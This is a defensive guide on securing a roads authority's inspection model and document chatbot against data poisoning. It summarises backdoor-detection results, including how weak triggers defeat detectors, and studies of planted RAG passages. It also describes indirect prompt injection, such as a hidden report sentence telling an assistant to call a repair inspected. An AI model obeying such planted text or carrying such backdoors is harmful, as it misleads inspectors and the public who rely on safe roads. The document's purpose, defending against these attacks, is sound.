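Suppose inspectors visit ten repairs per firm, chosen at random from those reported as thick, and the authority flags any firm with three or more defects. Among repairs reported as thick, 5 percent of the honest firms' are defective and 40 percent of the dishonest firm's are. The test then has an 83 percent chance of catching the dishonest firm and about a 1 percent chance of flagging any given honest one. It requires 500 visits and produces a false alarm in about half of its runs.

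The authority can also retrain the model without one contractor's records and compare the results. With the specialist's records, the model estimates a defect rate of 6 percent for joints. Without them, the estimate is 30 percent, based on 100 joint records, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The difference is too large to be chance, so the specialist's records contradict everyone else's. Inspectors would have to settle whether those records are false, because a specialist might build better joints.

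The model is small enough that the authority can do this for all 50 contractors and for all 1,225 pairs of them. Checking pairs matters because, when two firms collude, removing only one may not expose the manipulation. If two firms had each supplied 200 of the specialist's 400 joint records, with 60 of the 120 false findings each, removing either one would raise the estimated rate only to 10 percent, still below the threshold.

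The developer of a large language model can rarely afford to train another copy without a given supplier's data to see what difference the data makes. A developer that already combines the votes of several models trained on separate data can make a similar comparison without extra training, because only one of those models was trained on that supplier's data.

Retraining without the thin-asphalt firm's records would reveal little, because they only raise the defect rate for thick repairs from 5 to 6.4 percent, but visits to its repairs would expose the firm. Neither test is likely to find a backdoor, because ordinary test records don't contain the trigger.

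### Searching a model for backdoors

A buyer who receives a finished model usually can't retrain it or see its training data. From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting backdoors in such models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls backdoors "trojans". NIST and other evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

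Two methods did best at detecting backdoors. Weight analysis trains a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models, then applies it to the suspect model. For each possible wrong answer, trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that produces that answer on almost any case. If one works unusually well, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion is arguably the more successful method, though it needs much more computing.

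Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Models | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | Trigger inversion | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors, 2022 and 2023 | Trigger inversion | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Small networks that look for malicious PDF files, 2022 | Measuring which inputs the model relies on | Up to 0.99 |
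| Networks that look for traffic from hijacked computers, 2024 | Trigger inversion | 0.71 |
| Language models with a fixed trigger phrase and response, 2024 | Inverting the trigger or the response | 1.00 |
| Similar language models with less reliable triggers | The four best detectors from the 2024 language-model round | About 0.5 in the worst case |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because the test set had only 12 models and the backdoors were easy to find. Fine-tuning had taught the models the trigger phrases word for word, so a model given "mercury" would complete "mercury laboratory thermometer". In a later round, the evaluators planted subtler behaviour, such as answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest models because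 there are so many possible text inputs and newer triggers are so subtle.

The last row is the most worrying for a buyer. Backdoored models qualified for the original round only if their triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores, but when the evaluators ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the results ranged from good to no better than chance. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had lowered the scores only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. A weak backdoor can still be worth planting, since a paving firm with 160 defective repairs a year would profit from a trigger that worked on one in three.

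Backdoor detectors also transferred poorly to new kinds of model. One weight-analysis method scored 0.96 on the object-detection models of August 2022 but 0.52 on the more varied ones of February 2023. Some clean models caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts are worth finding because an attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers, but they aren't evidence of tampering.

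Removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved, according to Reese and colleagues. One team's method corrects a network's internal signals as it runs. In tests on image classifiers, triggers still worked 7 percent of the time, and the classifiers kept 96 percent of their ordinary accuracy. The team developed the method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and a buyer rarely has such a collection.

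The programme also tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only modestly reassuring, given the results on weak triggers.

The PDF round is the closest to the roads authority's situation. Its networks had two to seven layers and took as input 135 numbers describing each file. The evaluators planted the backdoors without changing any labels, as a contractor would have to. The detectors for that round learned from 120 example models. Training that many large models would be impractical, but the authority could train 120 small ones in an afternoon, planting backdoors in half of them.

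With logistic regression, the authority may not need a detector. The model has one weight for each column, so an engineer can list the weights and look for a large one that makes no sense, such as a strongly negative weight on an odd phrase in the remarks. If only one firm uses the phrase and the authority has trained 25 models, the weight will be large in one of them and zero in the other 24. Reese and colleagues found that oversized networks doing simple tasks give an attacker more room to hide a backdoor, which is a good reason for the authority to keep its model small.

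## How can the data a system reads while in use be protected?

Suppose the roads authority also buys a chatbot that answers inspectors' questions from the authority's manuals and contractors' uploaded reports. Safeguards on the training set would not protect it from a false report, because it can use the report in an answer without being trained on it. A contractor's false report could mislead an inspector within minutes of being uploaded.

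Many systems take in new data after release. Some look up documents or accept uploads, and others retrain every week on new records. OWASP rightly reasons that documents a chatbot looks up need the same controls as training data, because they steer its behaviour in the same way. The controls are harder to apply to a live document store, which changes while people are using it, than to training data, which can be checked just before a training run.

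### From a question to an answer

Most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the study that most later work on planted documents starts from, describe how it works:

1. The system stores its documents as short passages. An encoder, itself a small model, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is about.
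2. When somebody asks a question, an encoder turns the question into an embedding too. The system then fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings, often five.
3. A language model receives the question and the fetched passages, and writes an answer from them.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine,

(q·t) / (|q|·|t|),

where q is the question's embedding and t is the passage's. If the question's embedding were (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 and one at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The score doesn't depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it, so a false report about bridge joints is as easy to fetch as a true one.

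### False content and hidden instructions

One way a fetched document can do harm is by containing a false statement, as when a report lists the asphalt as 6 centimetres thick but the crew laid 4. The assistant repeats the false figure even though it is working as intended.

An uploaded report may also contain text that the model takes as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a sentence in the report might tell the assistant to describe the repair as already inspected. The model receives the inspector's question and the report as one stream of text and can confuse the two. An inspector may never see the sentence if it is in white letters on a white page. The portal can reduce this risk by converting each upload to plain text and showing inspectors exactly what the model receives.

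*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models by hiding instructions in material the models would read. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

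Even at a 0.5 percent success rate, a firm that submits 400 reports a year would have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once if each attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and few paving firms have the competitors' skills, but a firm can keep trying at almost no cost.

### How few planted documents it takes

Zou and colleagues planted false passages in three public text collections and asked a model 100 questions about each. With five planted passages per question, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91 to 99 percent of the questions. The planted passages were a tiny share of the collections, the largest of which had 8.8 million passages.

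The size of the collection mattered little because the model read only five passages per question. The attacker had to outrank only the few genuine passages closest to the question, so the millions on other subjects gave no protection. In the first collection, 96 percent of the passages the model read were planted.

Later attacks use a single planted document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 61 to 91 percent of questions this way, but its collections were tiny, and the success rate was lowest in the largest one.

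The study closest to the roads authority's situation is *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis about an assistant that answers questions on UK building regulations. The attack used five planted passages per question and succeeded on 33 of 150 questions.

| Study | Genuine passages in the collection | Planted per question | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
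|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million | 5 | 97%, 99% and 91% |
| Lu and colleagues | 115 to 9,139 | 1 | 61% to 91% |
| He | 850 | 5 | 22% |

The 22 percent success rate understates the harm, because He counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. Around half of the answers no longer gave the correct value. The answers' tone also gave little warning of the errors, since planting the passages lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but lowered the share of answers that sounded certain by only 4.3 points.

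He also planted forged notices claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed a rule. All 18 answers gave the forged value as current. Some also quoted the genuine 800-millimetre stair width as the superseded rule, so the scoring method marked them correct even though a builder would have followed the forged value. A paving firm could try the same thing by uploading a "revised specification" that allows thinner asphalt.

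Genuine documents can dilute false ones if they answer the same question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues took the collections that Zou and colleagues had used and added more passages containing the correct answers. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62 to 11 percent in one collection and from 81 to 20 percent in another. An attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which plants only one text per question, remained more effective. Its success rate fell from 88 to 50 percent and from 99 to 47 percent.

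The authority can use this for questions about its rules by storing the manual, a summary and worked examples that all give the same minimum thickness. It can't do so for a question about one pothole, because usually only one firm has written about that pothole.

### Who may add documents, and which ones the assistant may fetch

The best evidence supports limiting who can add documents. In one test of an AI assistant, a filter checked passages against a list of approved documents and their hashes, and kept out any passage from a document that wasn't on the list. The attack targeted the graph that the assistant builds from its documents, a network of short descriptions of things and how they relate. The filter cut the attack's success rate from 15.7 to 2.3 percent and raised the share of correct answers to the attacked questions from 42 to 86 percent, without lowering accuracy on other questions.

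The filter did not cover the graph built from the documents. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, the assistant still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, because the amendment's wording was already in the graph. Some planted claims also got past the filter through the graph, since its descriptions carried no record of their source. Anything a system derives from its documents, such as a graph or a summary, therefore needs the same filter as the documents.

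An approved list is less help against the authority's own contractors, because their reports belong on it. The authority also has to limit what each firm can influence once it is allowed to upload. A firm's account might be allowed to add reports on its own repairs but never a specification, and reports should be kept in a separate collection from the authority's manuals. The assistant would then answer questions about rules only from the manuals, where contractors can't add a forged specification.

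Company wikis and shared documents need the same separation. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists both, along with collections imported from third parties, as places where an attacker could plant text. A page that any employee or guest can edit shouldn't be grouped with the official manual just because both are internal.

Some questions, such as whether a repair met the minimum thickness, need both collections. For these, each passage should keep a label with its source, date and collection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the databases behind these assistants often carry little information about trust, and recommends keeping the source attached at every step from intake to answer. The assistant can then write "the firm reports 6 centimetres; the manual requires 5" instead of "the repair meets the standard". The firm's figure may still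 be false, but the inspector can see that it comes only from the firm.

### Agreement between independent sources

An assistant can also compare the fetched passages with one another. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the language model answer the question from each passage separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the more reliable sources. The language model then writes the final answer from that set alone.

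Suppose an inspector asks for the minimum thickness of a pothole repair. The manual, an inspector's guide and one firm's report give 5 centimetres, and two documents from a second firm give 4. The system uses the answer that the most passages agree on, so it answers 5. If the second firm had uploaded four documents, and the system had fetched those four and only the manual, it would have answered 4.

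Shen and colleagues prove that their method is very likely to exclude every planted passage if the system fetches many passages, at most a fifth of them are planted, and the contradiction checker rarely errs. The PoisonedRAG attack far exceeds that limit, since nearly all of the five passages fetched were planted. The proof suits web search, where getting several pages into the top results is hard. In a contractor portal, the authority can get closer to meeting the limit by fetching at most one passage per firm and treating firms with the same owner as one.

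Numbers need a separate comparison because embeddings barely register them. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 in a passage, and the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9998. Many encoders average the numbers they compute for each token, so changing t tokens in a passage of n tokens moves the embedding by at most

(t/n)·B,

where B is the largest change in any one token's numbers. In a 200-token report, changing a thickness that takes up two tokens moves the embedding by at most 1 percent of B. A filter that looks for passages with unusual embeddings will therefore miss a report that says 6 centimetres instead of 4.

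Patil's system extracts each figure, works out what it refers to and compares it with the same figure in other documents. It caught all 430 manipulations that Patil made to real US tax documents, whereas filters based on embeddings missed 79 to 90 percent of them. The method suits tax documents because several publications repeat the same figures. The thickness of a single repair usually appears only in the firm's own report, so the authority still depends on inspections to check it.

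Filters that judge a passage by its style or wording have a weaker record. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that these filters' reported success often depends on how the researchers built the planted documents. After they removed one telltale feature from a standard set of planted documents, a published filter missed 76 percent of them instead of 19 percent. Twelve of the 21 published evaluations they examined gave no false-alarm rate for the settings in use. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers who adapt to a defence routinely defeat it even when it had appeared to work. In He's tests, adapting did not help attackers against the approved list, which checks a document's source and hash rather than its wording.

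A safeguard can also reduce successful attacks but leave the assistant useless. Another of He's safeguards withheld any answer that a checking model couldn't confirm from the cited passages. It cut the attack's success rate to 4.6 percent by refusing 72 percent of the attacked questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90 to 15 percent. A buyer should ask for the refusal rate and the accuracy on ordinary questions as well as the attack success rate.

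### Limits on what the assistant may do

None of these checks reliably stops a hidden instruction, so the authority should also limit the damage one can do. If the assistant can close repair cases and send emails, a sentence in a report might get it to close the case, whereas an assistant that can only write text for an inspector can at worst give a misleading answer.

A simple rule is to require a person's approval for any action the assistant takes after reading something a contractor wrote, until a new conversation starts. The approval screen should show the action itself, such as "close case 1,204 without inspection", and not the assistant's summary, which the contractor's text may have influenced.

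For routine work, the authority can split the job in two. One model reads the report and fills in a form that accepts only a thickness between 0 and 30 centimetres, a date and one of four materials. A second program receives only the form, with no sentences from the report, and decides whether to put the repair on the inspection list. The firm can still lie about the thickness, so the form has to go through the same comparisons as any other record.

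The argument for these limits rests mainly on the system's design, because a program without permission to close cases can't close one, however persuasive the report. The limits are somewhat inconvenient for the authority, since inspectors must approve actions that the assistant could have taken alone. An inspector who approves a hundred harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them, so only the few actions that matter should require approval.

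### Holding documents back and taking them out

The authority has to decide whether a new document becomes available before or after someone has checked it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices in simulations. Checking first kept unchecked documents from users but delayed clean ones by up to 6.3 seconds. Showing documents at once made them available within 3 milliseconds, but planted ones stayed visible while the checker worked through its backlog.

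One compromise is to show a new document immediately and hide it if it hasn't passed the check by a deadline. During a backlog, this cut the median number of times the system fetched planted documents from 34 to 7. The deadline has to run separately from the checker, because when both shared one queue, a 50-fold backlog left documents visible 50 times as long as intended. The deadline can't help if the checker wrongly approves a planted document.

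A news service might need this compromise, but the roads authority doesn't. An inspector can wait a day for a new report, so the portal can hold reports back for checking, as it does with new training records.

Some false documents will get through, so the authority needs a fast way to remove them. Xu and colleagues mark a document as hidden in a separate record that the system checks before it returns any passage. This takes effect almost at once, and the text can be deleted afterwards, which is slower. Each passage is also labelled with its source, upload batch and version, so the authority can hide everything from a stolen account in one step.

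The authority must delete the original document and remove its traces from any graph, summary or saved answer. It also needs a permanent list of withdrawn documents so that restoring a backup doesn't bring them back. If the log records which passages went into each answer, the authority can find the inspectors who received a false answer. When the only clue is a wrong answer, *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) gives a method for working backwards from the question and the answer to the planted texts responsible.

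### Retraining on live data

The authority could also retrain its inspection model every week instead of every year, adding about 385 new records each time. The model would adapt faster to new materials, but a dishonest firm would also see the effect of its false records within days and could adjust them. Three safeguards slow such a firm down.

Delaying training on each record by, say, six weeks allows time for the month's delivery notes to arrive and for inspectors to revisit some of the repairs. The current model still scores each repair on the day of the upload, so inspections aren't held up. A six-week delay matters little for asphalt, but it would make a spam filter much less effective, because spammers change their messages daily. Disputed scores and other user ratings should be delayed too, since they are just as easy to falsify.

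Before the new model replaces the old one, the authority compares the two on a fixed set of repairs that its own engineers have cored, looking at each type of repair separately. In the bridge-joint fraud, this comparison would show the predicted defect rate for joints dropping from 30 to 6 percent. Contractors must have no way to add to this set of repairs.

Comparing each new model only with last week's would miss an attacker who shifts the predictions gradually. Suppose the authority blocks any model whose predicted rate for a type of repair has moved by more than 3 points in a week. A firm that pushes the joint rate down by 2 points a week passes every check, and after six weeks the rate is 18 percent, below the 20 percent threshold for inspection. The authority should also compare each new model with one that it approved at the start of the year. An improvement such as a better joint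 material will also trigger this check, so inspectors will have to visit some joints to find the cause.

The authority needs a freeze switch that stops the learning without stopping the service when a comparison fails or somebody reports a stolen account. The switch halts retraining and restores the last approved model, while new records collect in a holding area. This is a milder remedy than Microsoft's for its chatbot Tay, which it withdrew altogether. The assistant needs a similar switch that limits it to the authority's own manuals.

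Any engineer on duty should be able to use either switch without asking permission, because a false alarm only leaves the authority with a model that is a few weeks out of date. Turning learning back on should take two people. The authority should also test the switches before an emergency, because it can't restore a previous model that nobody has kept in working order.

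## What does an information security risk assessment of the data cover?

The roads authority can't afford every safeguard described so far, and some of them address things that are unlikely to happen there. A risk assessment helps it choose which ones to adopt. The assessors work out what could go wrong with the data, how likely that is, how bad it would be and what to do about it, and they record the answers in a table called the risk register.

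Two widely used guides to the method are ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 27005, and NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). Both cover information systems in general, so assessors have to work out how the method applies to training data.

### The steps in order

The assessors begin by listing the data and its sources. The authority's list would start with the repair records from 50 firms, the inspectors' findings, and the photographs with their labels from an outside company. It should also include things that affect the data but that few people think of as data, such as the labelling manual and the cleaning script. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) recommends identifying subcontractors as well as direct suppliers.

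For each item, the assessors then name who might manipulate it and why. NIST's list of hostile sources includes lone outsiders, trusted insiders, competitors, suppliers, customers and foreign states. It lists accidents, equipment failures and disasters separately. The assessors rate each hostile source on capability, intent and how precisely it picks its targets. A paving firm has little technical skill, but it has a clear motive and needs no skill to type a false thickness into a form.

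The assessment has to look for weaknesses beyond software. NIST includes poorly defined processes, dependence on suppliers, the number of people with access and how well the organisation has vetted them. If a dozen people at each firm can use the portal, 600 people whom the authority has never met can submit records. Accepting a single inspector's finding without a second opinion is also a weakness, and a security scanner would not detect it.

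In NIST's method, assessors estimate how likely someone is to attempt an attack within a stated period, such as a year, and how likely an attempt is to cause harm. They use one table to combine these estimates into an overall likelihood, and another to combine that likelihood with the level of harm to give the risk.

Next, the assessors choose a treatment. ISO lists several options: give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, share the risk through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keep it. The authority could stop using photographs if it can't trust the labels. Limiting each firm to 20 percent of the records for any type of repair makes a firm's lies less harmful, though it doesn't prevent them.

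Finally, every risk needs an owner and a review date. ISO defines the owner as someone with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. The head of IT therefore can't own every risk, because some call for actions outside that role's authority, such as sending an inspector to a bridge.

### A register for the roads authority

Here is a short register for the authority, with five risks:

| What could happen | Who might cause it, and why | Treatment | Owner | Next review |
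|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone submits false records from an account that stayed open after the contract ended | A former clerk who now works for a rival, or a thief | Accounts expire on the contract's end date | Portal manager | In three months |
| Someone edits the labelling manual, a shared file open to anyone with the link | A labeller, or a firm that wants its photographs to pass | Only two named people can edit the file, and labellers get a fixed copy | Data manager | Before the next batch of photographs |
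| A firm misreports its own repairs, perhaps with a bribed inspector | The firm, to avoid redoing bad work | Random second inspections, a limit on each firm's share, and delivery notes straight from the asphalt supplier | Head of inspections | Before the next training run |
| An intruder at the labelling company changes labels | A criminal gang, or someone it sells access to | Signed batches and prompt notice of breaches | Contracts manager | At renewal, or after any breach |
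| A mistake in the cleaning script corrupts the records | An engineer, by accident | A second person approves a summary of what changed | Data manager | After each change to the script |

The next table scores the same risks over one year on NIST's five-step scale, from very low to very high. An arrow separates the scores before and after treatment.

| Risk | Chance of an attempt or mistake | Chance that it does harm | Overall likelihood | Harm | Risk |
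|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired account | Moderate | High → very low | Moderate → low | Moderate | Moderate → low |
| Editable manual | Low | Very high → very low | Moderate → very low | High | Moderate → low |
| Misreporting firm | Moderate | Very high → moderate | High → moderate | High | High → moderate |
| Breached labelling company | Moderate | Low → very low | Low → low | High | Low → low |
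| Cleaning script | Low | High → low | Moderate → low | Moderate | Moderate → low |

The misreporting firm gets the worst risk score. Fifty firms have the motive, but the worst version of the attack also needs a corrupt inspector, so an attempt is somewhat likely in a given year. An attempt would probably succeed, because 51 false labels are enough to end the inspection of bridge joints. NIST counts harm as high if an organisation can no longer perform one of its primary functions, or if people could die. A year without joint inspections, when 30 percent of joints are defective, meets both criteria.

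After treatment, this risk is still moderate. The limit on each firm's share would stop the joint fraud, but an owner with a hidden second company could get around the limit. A firm can also still lie about a new repair when the model scores it. The head of inspections has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more second inspections.

The score for the labelling company doesn't change because it starts low and the scale is too coarse to show a small improvement. It starts low because the intruders in the reported breaches of data suppliers copied data and, as far as anyone knows, changed none. A leak of the photographs would need its own row. NIST also offers a scale from 0 to 100, but its "moderate" band runs from 21 to 79, so a risk can fall a long way without changing its label. The contract terms are probably still worth having because they cost little.

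### Why a generic assessment misses the lying contractor

An assessor using a standard security checklist asks who could read or change each store of data without permission. The dishonest paving firm is the authority's largest risk, but it never appears in the risk register because it breaks no access rule.

The usual definitions make this mistake more likely. NIST defines a threat as something that could do harm through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by making a service unavailable. A firm that files a false record about its own repair does none of these things.

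The same guide's catalogue of hostile events does, however, include an adversary who puts "false but believable data" into an organisation's systems, and its list of hostile sources includes suppliers. An assessor who works through both lists has a good chance of finding the lying contractor. ISO defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. If the authority's objective is to find bad repairs, a firm that hides them is a risk, whether or not it had permission to submit the record.

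It also matters where the assessors start. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results so that some risks go unnoticed, and suggests a second pass from another direction. Starting from weaknesses in the computer systems leads to the expired account and the open file. Starting from the harm leads further:

1. The authority stops inspecting bridge joints. What could cause that?
2. The model predicts a defect rate for joints below 20 percent. Why would it?
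3. Most of the joint records say "sound". How could they be wrong?
4. An intruder changed them, the script garbled them, or the people who entered them lied.

The current edition of ISO's standard describes two similar approaches. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, an explanation by a training and certification firm, contrasts an event-based approach, which considers what the people behind a risk want and how they might get it, with an asset-based approach, which examines assets, threats and weaknesses in detail. For contractors' data the event-based approach matters more, but an authority short of time may do only the asset-based one because it can reuse the inventory that its IT department already keeps.

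With either approach, it would help the authority to use a simple query to calculate what share of the records for each type of repair comes from the largest supplier. The share for joints is 80 percent, so the assessors can see that one firm's false records would matter most there, before they have any reason to suspect the firm.

### How much the likelihood scores are worth

The scores in the register are less precise than they look. NIST acknowledges that likelihood in its method is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a statistical probability. It also cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise.

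Small disagreements can change the outcome. Another assessor might rate the misreporting firm's chance of doing harm after treatment as low instead of moderate, since the limit on shares defeats the joint fraud, and neither assessor could prove the other wrong. With the low rating, the overall likelihood would be low and so would the risk, and the authority would have no reason to pay for more inspections.

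The assessors can estimate how often accidents happen by counting past events. A "low" score for the cleaning script means that it makes a mistake less than once a year but more than once in ten years, which the authority can check against its own records. The assessors have little comparable evidence for hostile acts, because there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a contractor poisoning training data to steer a model.

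Surveys are a poor substitute. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26 percent of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online (also called IO), which sells a compliance platform. In its press release, ISMS.online dates all of these attacks to the past year and attributes them to hackers who plant backdoors or sabotage performance.

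That would be about 780 organisations among the respondents alone, compared with a handful of publicly documented cases. Companies hide some incidents, but are unlikely to hide that many. Backdoors also barely affect ordinary test scores, so many real victims wouldn't know about them. It seems more likely that many respondents counted any bad data they had found, or any attempted attack. If a roads authority wrote "26 percent a year" into its risk register, the figure would probably measure something other than successful attacks.

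Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate reports that "around 25%" of organisations have been victims, most likely based on this study, though it doesn't name its source. It also states that joint reporting on AI data security confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The joint sheet from the NSA and its partners explains how such attacks could work and what they would cost, but describes no actual incident.

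There seems to be no published figure for how many organisations assess the risk to their training data, and the nearest evidence is indirect. In the same Censuswide survey, 54 percent of respondents admitted that their organisation had deployed AI too quickly. *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, a report on a poll by the professional association ISACA, found that 35 percent of organisations couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI-powered attack. An AI-powered attack uses AI rather than tampering with it, but an organisation that can't tell whether it was attacked will have little evidence for a likelihood score.

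The authority can collect some evidence of its own. If inspectors revisit 150 repairs drawn at random from all 20,000 and find no false record, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share of false records is below about 2 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02). But 2 percent of 20,000 is 400 records, and 51 were enough for the joint fraud. A clean result would therefore justify a lower score for widespread cheating but would do little to lower the score for cheating by one careful specialist.

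When evidence is this thin, NIST suggests showing the uncertainty, for instance by giving a range instead of a single value. The register could list the misreporting firm as "low to moderate" after treatment, with the reasons beside it. The head of inspections could then see that the decision depends on how hard it is to hide a second company, which the authority can investigate.

Scores also go out of date because people react to safeguards, which NIST calls threat shifting. An adversary may wait, choose another target, spend more or change methods. If the authority announces second inspections for bridge joints, a dishonest firm may misreport culverts instead. Under ISO's guidance, an organisation revisits individual scenarios fairly often in an operational cycle, and reconsiders the whole assessment in a slower strategic cycle or after a major change. The NSA and its partners recommend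 testing again whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model. The authority would therefore review the misreporting-firm scenario before every training run and the whole register perhaps once a year.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on this subject is the joint sheet of May 2025 from agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA and its partners recommend ten practices:

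1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Check the data with hashes during storage and transport.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process the data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify the data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
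10. Keep assessing the risks.

For the last practice, the agencies point to two NIST frameworks, one for information systems in general and one for AI. (The sheet misprints the number of the general one, which is SP 800-37.)

Practices 2 to 9 mostly protect the data from intruders, thieves and leaks. Only the first addresses accuracy, and its advice to use authoritative sources is hard to follow when the only source on a pothole is the firm that filled it. Later in the sheet, the agencies recommend cross-checking facts during collection, which is closer to what the authority needs.

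When the poisoned examples are few, they suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. But later in 2025, experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean text does little against backdoors.

*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, comes closest to addressing the problem of dishonest contractors. The centre notes that whoever creates and labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. It recommends vetting labellers in proportion to the harm that wrong labels could do, with stricter checks for a self-driving car than for a research project. Where vetting isn't feasible, it recommends splitting the data so that no labeller sees a large part of it, and auditing labels at random. It recommends techniques for finding poisoned examples only as a last resort, because researchers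 have tested them mainly in academic settings.

The roads authority would have to split the photographs separately for each type of repair, for the same reason it limits each firm's share separately for each type.

DataGuidance's *UK* notes that the centre published an updated version of these principles in May 2024. The centre refers readers to a report on AI data supply chains by ETSI, a European standards body. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which accompanies a voluntary code, also lists ETSI reports among its references.

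Almost none of this binds the roads authority:

| Document | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| Joint sheet on AI data security, May 2025 | No |
| Australian supply-chain guidance, October 2025 | No |
| UK principles for machine learning, 2022 and 2024 | No, and the NCSC adds that they are not a checklist |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | No. It helps organisations meet the requirements of another standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which a contract can make binding |
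| NIST's risk assessment guide | Only for US federal agencies, and only where federal policy requires it |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint sheet. New Zealand's cyber security centre has republished the Australian guidance, also as advice.

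### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the exception in the table, mentions data poisoning by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The same duty covers the poisoning of pre-trained components, such as a model that a developer builds on, and inputs designed to make the model err.

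The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. An authority that builds a model for its own inspectors would be the provider, but a city that buys the same model from a software company would not be.

"High-risk" is a legal category, and the authority's model may not fall into it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A lawyer could argue that a model for choosing which repairs to inspect is a safety component because it protects drivers, or that it is not because it only sorts the inspectors' work. The authority should get this question answered early, because the answer determines whether the Act's requirements are a legal duty or only good advice.

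The wording also leaves some doubt about contractors. The article first requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and a paving firm with a valid account isn't obviously unauthorised. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it probably covers the lying contractor too. But a provider that looked only for intruders could argue that it had complied, which leaves the same gap as the generic risk assessment.

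These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A 2026 amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay gives the authority time, but a model trained in April 2027 could still be in use when the duties begin, and the authority can't easily recreate provenance records it didn't keep for that training run.

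### Terms for suppliers

Much of the risk treatment in the register depends on other companies, so contracts with them have to cover it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends raising security with suppliers early and writing the requirements into the agreement, including who is responsible for what. It suggests terms such as a right to audit, continuity of service requirements and limits on the supplier's use of the customer's data for training.

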